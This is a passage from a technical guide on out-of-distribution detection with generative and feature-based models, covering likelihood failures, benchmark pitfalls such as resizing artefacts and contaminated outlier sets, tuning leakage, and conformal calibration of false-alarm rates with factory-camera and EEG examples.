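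The ImageNet-200 results are much worse. With near outliers, the feature likelihood was barely better than guessing. At a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was 93%, compared with 54% to 65% for the six other methods. Even a Gaussian that treated the features as independent did better, scoring 0.709 on near outliers and 0.772 on far ones. Järve and colleagues suspect their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or needed longer training. On CIFAR-100, new images received lower likelihoods than training images, which suggests overfitting. A density model on features still has to fit well, and a builder can at least check for overfitting without outliers by comparing the likelihoods of training and held-out images.

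The class-based score held up better on ImageNet-200. But it depends on how clearly one class stands out, so it probably shares some faults of classifier confidence, such as low scores for ordinary photographs with two plausible labels.

Nearest neighbours beat both likelihoods in every row and needed no density model. Training the diffusion model took about 200 minutes on a GPU for each CIFAR dataset and about 19 hours for ImageNet-200. A builder should therefore try nearest neighbours first and train a generative model on the features only with some reason to expect it to do better.

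### What features leave out

If a network gives a scratched part and a perfect part the same features, every detector built on those features gives them the same score. The best detector on features can never beat the best detector on pixels, because any test on the features is also a test on the image. Features can still help because nobody has the best detector on pixels, and a practical detector may do better once distracting detail is removed. The builder needs to know whether the faults are removed with it.

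*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tests detection of handwritten digits altered in 15 ways. Similarity to the training digits, measured with features from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, detected 11 of the alterations with AUROCs of at least 0.95, including fog, blur and stray lines. The AUROC was only 0.620 for rotated digits, 0.698 for sheared ones, 0.707 for shifted ones and 0.788 for rescaled ones. Some of these digits may look like normal handwriting. But ignoring small changes in position and angle also helps a network classify images, so its features may miss them, which would be a serious weakness if the factory camera had to detect a misaligned part.

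Pretraining can also make a test too easy. ImageNet includes many animals and vehicles, so EfficientNet had learned to recognise the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10 before Kirichenko and colleagues used that dataset as outliers. Their near-perfect scores on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to kinds of objects missing from the pretraining data. The classifiers in Järve and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests avoid this problem if they were trained only on the normal classes, but such training can also lead a network to discard information that doesn't help separate those classes.

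Before building a detector on features, the builder can simulate each important fault on held-out images and train a simple classifier to separate the altered images from the originals by their features. If the classifier does badly even with labelled examples, the builder should look for another network or add a detector that works on pixels.

### Restricting the flow

Another option is to keep the pixels and make them harder for the flow to exploit. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with Real NVP. In one, they divided the image into quadrants, so that information from one quadrant had to pass through several layers before the flow could use it to predict the same quadrant. In the other, they forced the network inside each layer to pass its information through a bottleneck of a few dozen values.

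Both changes helped flows trained on FashionMNIST, which then gave clothing higher likelihoods on average than MNIST digits. The bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothing about the same. For flows trained on CelebA, both changes narrowed the gap, but SVHN house numbers still scored slightly higher than portraits. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the properties that let flows generate detailed images can also harm detection. Someone who needs both generation and detection may be better off with two models.

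### Mixture priors

Flows and VAEs usually map their data to a single Gaussian in latent space, but a dataset of trousers and shoes has separate clusters. A continuous, invertible map cannot split one connected region into two, so it leaves an area of fairly high density between the clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of several Gaussians placed far apart. They assigned each training image to a component in advance, using its label or a clustering algorithm, and scored new images under the whole mixture.

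They first showed the effect on points from two clusters in a plane. A flow with the usual Gaussian base distribution gave points in the gap between the clusters an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for the real data. With two Gaussians as the base, the average in the gap fell to −40.11.

For images, they trained on only the trousers and trainers in FashionMNIST and used MNIST's digits as outliers. The digits' average negative log-likelihood rose from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE, which made their likelihoods lower than the clothing's. Glow's increase of about 1,300 is close to what one would expect if the digits' codes fell between the two components, which were centred at +50 and −50 with a variance of 1. A code halfway between them has a log-density about 1,250 nats below the peaks.

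Simpler training data alone did not produce this effect. Models with one Gaussian that were trained on only trousers or only trainers still gave digits much higher likelihoods than the mixture models did.

Kamoi and Kobayashi acknowledge that the method is difficult to apply to complex datasets. With four kinds of clothing, the mixture reduced the problem less. A single CIFAR-10 category was too diverse, so they used one cluster of images from each of two categories. The mixture then lowered the likelihood of SVHN, but only slightly for Glow.

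Moving the components further apart had little effect on the likelihood of new clothing images. The main experiments measure likelihoods, not sample quality, so a builder who also wants to generate images should inspect some samples. Mixture priors seem worth trying only for data with a few compact, well-separated groups, such as data from a machine with three operating modes.

### Hierarchical codes

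A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden codes. Each code generates the next shallower one, and the shallowest generates the image. Ideally, the deep codes describe the subject and the shallow ones add texture. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021), by Havtorn and colleagues, applies these models to out-of-distribution detection.

The hierarchy lets a builder compute a likelihood ratio from one model. The builder computes the likelihood bound twice, first inferring all the codes from the image, then inferring only the deep codes and letting the model generate the shallow ones. If the second bound is much lower, the deep codes explain the image poorly, and the model was relying on shallow codes to reproduce the image's details. Computing this score doesn't change the trained model or its samples.

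This works only if the deep codes contain useful information, which training does not guarantee. *Missing Data Imputation and Acquisition with Deep Hierarchical Models* (2022) warns that a model with a powerful decoder tends to use only its shallowest layers. *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* (2017) argues that typical hierarchical VAEs do not learn a hierarchy of features. To check, the builder can hold an image's deep codes fixed and redraw the shallow ones several times. If the resulting images have nothing in common, the ratio is unlikely to help.

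### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Adding noise to SVHN images lowers their likelihood, as an earlier section described, but a working detector needs a way to choose which images to add it to. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (February 2026) proposes SPEM, a method that sets the amount of noise by an image's similarity to the training images. It compares features from a pretrained ResNet-152 to find the highest cosine similarity, $\lambda$, between the new image and any training image. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the new image and computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow.

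With $\alpha = 0.4$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.10 for one with a similarity of 0.75. The flow needs no retraining, so its samples do not change.

The paper tests ten pairs of datasets using a residual flow, another kind of normalizing flow. One variant discards the image and gives the flow only the noise. The table shows AUROCs for six pairs.

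| Training data | Out-distribution | Raw likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

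SPEM's scores are excellent, but similarity alone equals or beats it on nine of the ten pairs, and the paper does not claim otherwise. It takes the noise-only variant's success as evidence that entropy matters more to a flow's likelihood than image content does. A simpler explanation for the variant's AUROCs is that stronger noise is less likely under the flow, so the likelihood ranks images in nearly the same order as the similarity that set the noise level.

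To test whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less informative, the paper replaces the real similarities with random numbers that separate the two sources with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM raises this to between 0.785 and 0.819 for flows trained on SVHN. But the raw likelihood scores at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so the random numbers make a nearly perfect detector much worse. A builder who has the pretrained features should start with the similarity alone.

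### What to try first

For images, the builder can start with nearest-neighbour distances on pretrained features. These need no outliers and no training, and they provide a baseline that any density model on the same features should have to beat. The features may not capture scratches, misalignment or sensor noise, so it is sensible to add a second detector that works on pixels.

The evidence for sensor signals is thinner and comes mostly from tables of measurements. Successive readings are usually similar, as neighbouring pixels are, so a flow trained on the raw signal may learn little more than how to predict each reading from those around it. It seems safer to summarise each stretch of signal with a few dozen features, such as its average, spread, slope and power at different frequencies, and use the likelihood of those features. A separate alarm for unusually low variation would catch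 a stuck sensor, whose constant readings could receive a high likelihood from a density model.

For text, a builder who has fine-tuned a language model can start with the likelihood ratio between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Without a fine-tuned model, the natural choice is distances between a pretrained model's representations, which did well in the newsgroup test described earlier. A large language model has probably trained on text like the test outliers, so these distances may work better in tests than on new kinds of text. This matters less for the ratio, because the base model is supposed to describe the outliers well.

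## Building a realistic test

A detector that separates animals from house numbers almost perfectly may still miss an unfamiliar machine part. The builder therefore has to test it on the kinds of inputs the system is likely to receive, and check that it isn't using a shortcut to pass the test. Researchers have found several such shortcuts, some in widely used benchmarks.

### Choosing the test inputs

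For the factory camera, the builder can turn the written specification described earlier into a test as follows:

1. List everything that could change between the part and the model's input. Examples are a new product, a tool left on the belt, a different lamp, a dirty lens and a software update that compresses images more strongly. People who work on the line will know of others.
2. Mark each change with the correct response from the specification: always an alarm for an unfamiliar part, but an alarm for a new lamp only if the classifier fails under it.
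3. Produce each covariate shift at several strengths, for example with the lamp at 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of its normal brightness. At each strength, measure both the classifier's error rate and the share of images that the detector flags.
4. Include outliers that closely resemble normal parts, such as the same bolt with a different thread, and outliers that don't, such as a glove or an empty tray.
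5. Add rare but normal inputs to the familiar side of the test. A part that the factory makes twice a year may look unusual to the model, but flagging it is still a false alarm.
6. Don't look at any results on the kinds of outlier set aside for the final test until then.

Results at each severity of corruption are more useful than one overall figure. Bomatter and colleagues pooled all severities of each corruption, so a builder can't tell from SITN's AUROC of 0.60 for reduced contrast whether it misses only mild changes or does badly at every severity.

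Near and far outliers also need separate results, because an average over both depends heavily on how many of each the test contains. OpenOOD, the benchmark suite that Järve and colleagues used, sorts its outliers this way and provides trained classifiers, so researchers can compare detectors on the same features. It is useful for comparing general methods, but the builder still has to photograph the factory's own tools and lamps.

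*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) argues for testing detectors on many types of shift. It introduces BROAD, a benchmark with ImageNet as the familiar data and five types of shift, and finds recent detectors unreliable on it. It explains that researchers have concentrated on particular shifts, so their methods often fail on others. It warns against detectors that succeed only on "unexpected inputs that are expected" and calls for similar tests with other familiar data, including text and audio.

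Each kind of outlier needs enough examples. If the detector catches all 20 photographs of a tool, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With 400 photographs and no misses, the limit is 0.7%. Both figures assume the photographs are independent, so 400 pictures of one wrench taken in a single afternoon provide much less evidence about the miss rate.

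### Testing both directions

Testing a pair of datasets in both directions means training one model on each and using the other dataset as the outliers. This is a good way to discover that a score has little to do with the training data, so it is useful even to a builder who will never train the factory camera on wrenches.

When two datasets swap roles as training set and out-of-distribution set, the two AUROCs of any score that ignores its training data add up to 1, ties aside. For example, a detector that just flags simple images will usually rate SVHN's house numbers as more suspicious than CIFAR-10's photographs, whichever set it trained on. If its AUROC is 0.92 when it trains on CIFAR-10, it must be 0.08 when it trains on SVHN, because the swap turns every correctly ordered pair of images into a wrongly ordered one and vice versa.

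*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports results in both directions for several detectors. The paper's own detector, DiffPath, uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise, measures the slope and curvature of the path, and compares them with those of familiar images. A single diffusion model trained on ImageNet can be used for every dataset, because only the familiar images used for comparison change. The sums in the table are calculated from the published AUROCs.

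| Score | CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN outliers | SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 outliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.990 | 1.081 |
| Likelihood corrected for complexity | 0.921 | 0.080 | 1.001 |
| DiffPath with an untrained network | 0.338 | 0.665 | 1.003 |
| DiffPath with an ImageNet model | 0.856 | 0.943 | 1.799 |

With both columns, the score seems to measure little more than how simple an image is, whereas the first column alone would suggest that the complexity correction had solved the problem. The other two pairings of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA show the same pattern, with sums of 1.001 and 1.000. The same comparison lists earlier results for the complexity correction with Glow, but only with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, so readers could not have spotted the problem from those results.

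The untrained network is a useful control. Its AUROC of 0.665 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 could pass for a modest success by itself, but its average over all twelve pairs that Heng and colleagues tested was 0.501.

Two versions of the same correction can also behave quite differently. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching models and PNG, and their AUROCs for the two directions in the table add up to 1.511. On CelebA against SVHN, their version ranked most images backwards, while the diffusion version scored 0.972. One possible reason is a difference in units that lets the compressed size outweigh the likelihood, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

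### Traces of image processing

A sum close to 2 does not prove that a detector works either. DiffPath, the diffusion-based detector mentioned earlier, seemed nearly perfect in both directions between CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but its score on CIFAR-10 against CelebA came from the blur of enlarged images.

The ImageNet diffusion model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so software has to enlarge CIFAR-10's images but shrink CelebA's portraits, which stay sharp.

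Heng and colleagues fixed this by shrinking the portraits to 32 by 32 and then enlarging both sets to 64 by 64, so that both have the same blur. The table compares AUROCs for DiffPath.

| Familiar data | Outliers | Unequal resizing | Equal resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
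| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Average of twelve pairs | | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN did not change, because both datasets start at 32 by 32 pixels and always had the same blur. This is good evidence that resizing caused the other differences. Blur accounted for all of DiffPath's apparent success on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, but for only a small part of its success on SVHN against CelebA, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

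Other kinds of processing can also leave traces. SITN, for example, is very good at detecting compression. If the outliers in a test were JPEG files and the familiar images were not, such a detector could score very well regardless of what the images showed.

A simple check is to put held-out familiar images through every processing step the outliers went through, including any enlargement and compression. If the detector then flags many more of them, it is responding to the processing. The builder of the factory's detector should be especially careful with outliers photographed on a phone or downloaded from the internet.

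Processing all images the same way also has a drawback, since shrinking an image can remove the fine scratch the detector needs to find. Photographing the outliers with the factory's own camera avoids this problem. Sharpness is a legitimate clue only if outliers in actual use will also differ in sharpness from normal images.

### Familiar objects among the outliers

The outliers in a test may contain objects that the system learned to recognise. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as familiar if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 training classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

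| Outlier set | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories overlap with ImageNet classes by definition. Places, for example, has a hayfield category, and hay is an ImageNet class. Other images include an ImageNet object by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife. The striped category in Textures often shows zebras, which are also an ImageNet class, so some of the confidence in striped textures that Li and colleagues criticised may have been justified.

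Such images limit the score that even a perfect detector can reach. If a share $c$ of the supposed outliers look just like training images, the detector can do no better than guess on them, so its AUROC is at most

$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

For Places, this gives about 0.70. For the iNaturalist plants, it gives 0.99 (both calculated from the table).

The errors can also favour the worse detector. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted its confidence as a miss. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as a successful detection. Removing the contaminated images cut the measured miss rate by more than half in some cases. In Species, over 85% of the images counted as misses for one strong detector contained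 a training class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 categories. They inspected every image themselves and discarded any in which they could not rule out a training class. They displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image to help them remember all 1,000 classes.

They recommend publishing results for each category, because an average can hide serious failures. The detector with their best average result missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. They chose the categories deliberately, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a system might encounter. The average over the 64 categories is therefore a convenient summary of the test but does not estimate the miss rate in use.

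Whether an image is contaminated depends on what the detector is for. A photograph that shows hay is a poor outlier if the aim is to find objects the classifier can't name, but it may be a good one if the aim is to detect images from a different source, which is closer to what a generative model measures. Whoever builds the factory's detector should decide beforehand whether a wrench lying next to a normal part counts as an outlier, and label the test images accordingly.

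### Blank images and other simple checks

A failed camera may send a black image, and generative models can give such constant images very high likelihoods. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest testing these inputs separately from natural photographs. They provide 17 kinds of synthetic image, with 400 examples of each. The builder sets the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Each kind of synthetic image is a separate test, which the detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the examples. The builder reports the number of failed tests, which should be zero.

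Many otherwise good detectors failed. Mahalanobis distance on the features of ConvNext, a convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, accepted every black, white and grey image. Yet it accepted only 2.8% of images in a separate single-colour test, so a builder who ran just that test would have missed the problem. On a vision transformer with similar pretraining, the same detector accepted none of these images, so the network and the score need testing together.

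A builder can often construct further tests by using a score's formula to find changes to an image that would leave the score the same. An early version of DiffPath used only the squared size of its measurements, which discards their sign. Heng and colleagues reasoned that this version could not tell an image from its negative, and it scored 0.500 on CIFAR-10 against negatives of CIFAR-10. A version with six measurements that keep their signs scored 0.994.

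### How tuning creates an advantage

Most detectors have settings, and the choice of settings can decide which method wins. *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2018) compared six methods on 35 non-image datasets. The methods included a VAE and a feature-matching generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained partly to reproduce the discriminator's internal features. These detectors used reconstruction errors and discriminator outputs instead of likelihoods.

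They tried many settings for each method and picked the best setting in four different ways. The table gives each method's average rank among the six, where 1 is best.

| How they chose the settings | Nearest neighbours | VAE | Feature-matching GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the test data | 3.94 | 2.07 | 1.99 |
| AUROC on training data with labelled anomalies added | 3.13 | 2.84 | 2.33 |
| Anomalies found in the most suspicious 5% of that data | 2.57 | 2.73 | 3.49 |
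| Anomalies found in the most suspicious 1% | 2.14 | 2.93 | 4.30 |

The GAN ranked first when its settings were chosen on the test data, but fifth under the last rule, in which someone inspects the few most suspicious inputs and keeps the setting that found the most real anomalies. This rule is the closest to practice. Under it, the GAN's average AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, while that of nearest neighbours fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. No generative model beat nearest neighbours by a statistically significant margin unless its settings were chosen on the test data.

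The GAN's advantage is probably due in part to its larger number of settings, up to 450 compared with at most 5 for nearest neighbours. Suppose every setting of both methods has a true AUROC of 0.85, and measurements on a small test set vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of 5 settings will measure about 0.885 on average and the best of 450 about 0.94. Real settings share some of their error because they use the same test data, so their best scores would be inflated less. Some of the GAN's advantage may also have been real, but a builder without labelled anomalies could not have obtained it.

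### Three sources of data

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a test that separates tuning outliers from test outliers. It uses three datasets at a time:

1. Train the underlying model on the familiar data.
2. Use held-out familiar data and a first outlier dataset to choose the threshold and any other settings.
3. Measure accuracy on new familiar data and a second outlier dataset, in equal numbers.
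4. Repeat with every suitable combination of outlier datasets and average the results.

A binary classifier trained to separate the familiar data from the first outliers shows why the third dataset is necessary. It was nearly perfect on new examples from the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy on the unseen outliers was 68% (guessing would give 50%). In general, the more a method could adapt to the first outliers, the more an ordinary two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

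The detector based on PixelCNN++ likelihoods had surprisingly low average accuracy and was worse than guessing in some settings. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that the model's likelihoods are unreliable far from the training data. The best method, ODIN, averaged less than 80% accuracy. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was ready for use on high-dimensional images.

This protocol also tests the threshold, which the AUROC does not. If the first set of outliers has lower likelihoods than the familiar data and the second has higher ones, a rule that flags low likelihoods may work perfectly on the first set but accept all of the second. An AUROC near zero on the second set would also reveal the problem, but only if the researcher reports it instead of reversing the score.

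The second outlier dataset is useful only if it differs from the first. Someone who tunes on CIFAR-100 and tests on another collection of similar photographs learns little about how the detector handles other kinds of outlier. Shafaei and colleagues recommend datasets with no labels in common. For the factory camera, the builder could tune the detector on images of tools and packaging, then test it on images of parts from other product lines.

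### Rankings that change with the data

Even without leakage, the best detector on one test may be among the worst on another. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three classifier-based detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets, using one training procedure, and found that none was best on every pair.

The amount of training data also changed the ranking. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets, but on only 3 with a tenth of the data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. A factory with a few hundred photographs should therefore compare detectors using that many, since the best one on a large benchmark may not be the best with so little data.

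Two small constructed examples illustrate that the disagreement between methods is not just a matter of implementation. In the first, the outliers lie far from the training data and also far from the boundary between its two classes. A classifier is very confident about them, so softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points, and softmax confidence has an AUROC of 1, while distance has an AUROC of 0.325.

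These results are for classifiers, but the same caution applies to the nearest-neighbour distances recommended earlier as a first detector for images. They did well on OpenOOD, but on NINCO, with a pretrained vision transformer, Bitterwolf and colleagues found them much worse than softmax confidence. On raw images, Shafaei and colleagues found nearest neighbours competitive at 784 values per image but close to random guessing on larger images. Nearest-neighbour distances are still a good baseline because they take little compute and have few settings to tune, but a builder would need to test them on the factory's own images before adopting them.

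Tajwar and colleagues conclude that detecting every possible outlier is too broad a problem, and they recommend looking for narrower problems on which methods perform consistently. For the builder, this means choosing the detector that works best on the listed shifts, even if another has a higher average score on public benchmarks.

### What to report with a new generative model

Researchers who publish a new generative model can spare builders much of this work by reporting how it behaves as a detector. A useful report would include:

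1. The AUROC for every pair of datasets tested, in both directions and including values below 0.5. The direction of the score should be fixed in advance, because turning 0.1 into 0.9 by reversing it requires knowing the outliers. Miss rates at a stated false-alarm rate should accompany the AUROCs, with separate results for each kind and severity of shift.

2. Results on black, white and grey images and on random static. These take minutes to produce, and a separate pass or fail for each prevents an average from hiding a failure.

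3. Simple baselines on exactly the same images. Good choices are the raw likelihood, the compressed file size by itself, nearest-neighbour distances and the same detector with an untrained network. If file size alone does as well as the new score, the model may be adding nothing.

4. The variation between training runs, which resampling the test images does not measure. Published figures can differ enormously. For WAIC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Bomatter and colleagues came nowhere near the original perfect score, the table in Heng and colleagues gives an even lower AUROC of 0.143, taken from another paper.

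5. All image processing, including the original sizes, the order and method of resizing, the file formats and any added noise. DoSE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA is 0.995 with Glow in the table of Heng and colleagues, and 0.432 in the flow matching tests of Bomatter and colleagues. The models differ, but so may the preparation of the portraits, and without full details nobody can tell which matters more.

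6. Every use of outlier data, including for pretraining, tuning and the choice of score, along with the number of settings tried. DiffPath's average AUROC was 0.850 with the diffusion model trained on ImageNet and 0.931 with one trained on CelebA. Most of the gain came from tests that involved CelebA, and in some of those the portraits were the outliers. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.502 to 0.897, but the diffusion model had already trained on portraits from the collection it was supposed to find unfamiliar.

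## Thresholds, abstention and a clinical example

AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but a detector in use must classify each input as it arrives. This requires a threshold and a plan for the inputs that exceed it. The builder can set the threshold using only normal data held out from training.

### Ranking a new score

The standard method comes from conformal inference, a set of statistical techniques that give error guarantees for almost any model's output. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse it for outlier detection. It has four steps:

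1. Finish training the detector and fix all its settings.
2. Score $n$ normal inputs that played no part in training or tuning. These are the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with higher meaning more suspicious.
3. Count how many calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score $s(x)$, and compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

4. Flag the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the builder will accept.

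Suppose the factory camera has 999 calibration images, and 12 of them score at least as high as a new image. Then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$, so the detector flags the image if the false-alarm rate is set at 5%, but not if it is set at 1%.

If the new image is normal, its score is another draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking and has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores and however well the generative model fits, but it requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new one is equally probable.

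The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, a guide and software package for these methods. With 99 calibration images, a detector set to a false-alarm rate below 1% can never flag anything.

Bomatter and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of SITN, the detector that tests the noise behind an image, after calibration, but the bound is very loose. With 2,500 calibration images to combine SITN's two statistics and another 2,500 to set the threshold for a 1% target, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that the actual rate is below about 16% (calculated from their formula). The rate they measured on CIFAR-10 was close to the target.

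### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the builder might have collected. Any particular set may contain too few unusual inputs, and the detector will then raise too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. With a 5% target and 99 calibration images, the long-run false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of falling between 1.7% and 10%. With 999 images, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%.

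Both ranges come from the Beta distribution, which *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) suggests using to plan data collection. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that adjusts the p-values so that they are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but the detector may then catch fewer outliers.

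The guarantee is also an average over normal inputs. If 2% of normal parts are of a rare type and the detector flags every part of that type, the overall false-alarm rate can still be 5%. Calibrating each type separately solves this if there are enough examples of each.

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) does this for classes of astronomical spectra, but still reports a false-alarm rate of about 25% among the fifth of normal spectra with the highest anomaly scores. This is largely because nearly all false alarms fall in that fifth, so a 5% rate across all normal spectra becomes about 25% within it. But an astronomer who examines only high-scoring spectra will encounter the higher rate.

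Calibration doesn't measure how many outliers a detector misses. A detector that scored images at random would have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% after calibration, but it would catch only 5% of outliers. A likelihood score that gives house numbers higher likelihoods than the training images would have the same false-alarm rate and catch even fewer of the house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues can analyse SITN's miss rate only by assuming a particular kind of outlier, whose noise has the wrong variance. The builder's only evidence about misses therefore comes from the test on realistic outliers.

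### Drift and repeated measurements

Normal data change after calibration as lamps age and suppliers alter their materials. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which calibrates an email classifier, bounds the resulting false-alarm rate by $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the old and new normal data (the largest difference in probability between the two for any set of inputs). A distance of 0.02 could therefore raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%.

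In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured the effect in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate had a rate of 19.4% on new normal data. Calibrating on held-out data from the test source reduced the rate to 10.0%. Some of the excess may have occurred because the networks were trained on the calibration data, which is another reason to hold those data out.

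If only the mix of normal inputs has changed, the builder can reweight the calibration scores. Suppose 10% of the calibration images were taken under a new lamp that now lights 50% of parts. Each of those images should get a weight of 5, and each of the others a weight of 5/9. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this works only where the old and new data overlap. Reweighting can't correct for the new lamp if the calibration set has no images taken under it.

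Repeated measurements cause a different problem. Two hundred samples from one patient resemble each other, so they provide much less information about the next patient than samples from 200 people would. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, show that data grouped in this way can violate exchangeability, and they restore the guarantee by giving each group equal total weight. Applied to a detector with $K$ calibration patients, their weighting gives

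$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k}{K+1}$$

where $a_k$ is the share of patient $k$'s samples that score at least as high as the new one. With 50 patients and 200 samples from each, the ordinary formula appears to allow p-values as small as 1 in 10,001. The grouped formula cannot go below 1 in 51, or about 2%, so 50 patients are too few to set a 1% false-alarm rate by this method. The guarantee applies to one sample from a new patient. A healthy patient with unusual brain activity may still set off many false alarms in a row.

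### Why most alarms may be false

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are correct. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers and the detector catches a share $t$ of them, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

The table applies this to a million inputs, of which 0.1% are outliers, and assumes that the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

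| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer outliers. For a camera that photographs one part per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 4,300 false alarms a day and 82 correct ones. Inspectors would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Even so, the detector would be better than none if a missed part cost more than about 53 times as much as an unnecessary inspection.

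When inputs arrive in batches, the builder can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is now the target false discovery rate. It then flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this controls the false discovery rate on average for conformal p-values, even though they all share one calibration set. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues, 18% of the alarms were false, against a target of 20%, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

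This is much harder when outliers are rare. To flag exactly ten inputs in a batch of 10,000 at a 20% target, the procedure needs ten p-values of at most 0.0002, which requires at least 4,999 calibration images. With fewer images, it may flag nothing.

### Altered brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A model trained on recordings from one hospital may fail on recordings made with other equipment or processed differently, yet still assign high confidence to its answers. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested whether detectors could catch such changes and whether catching them made the diagnoses more reliable.

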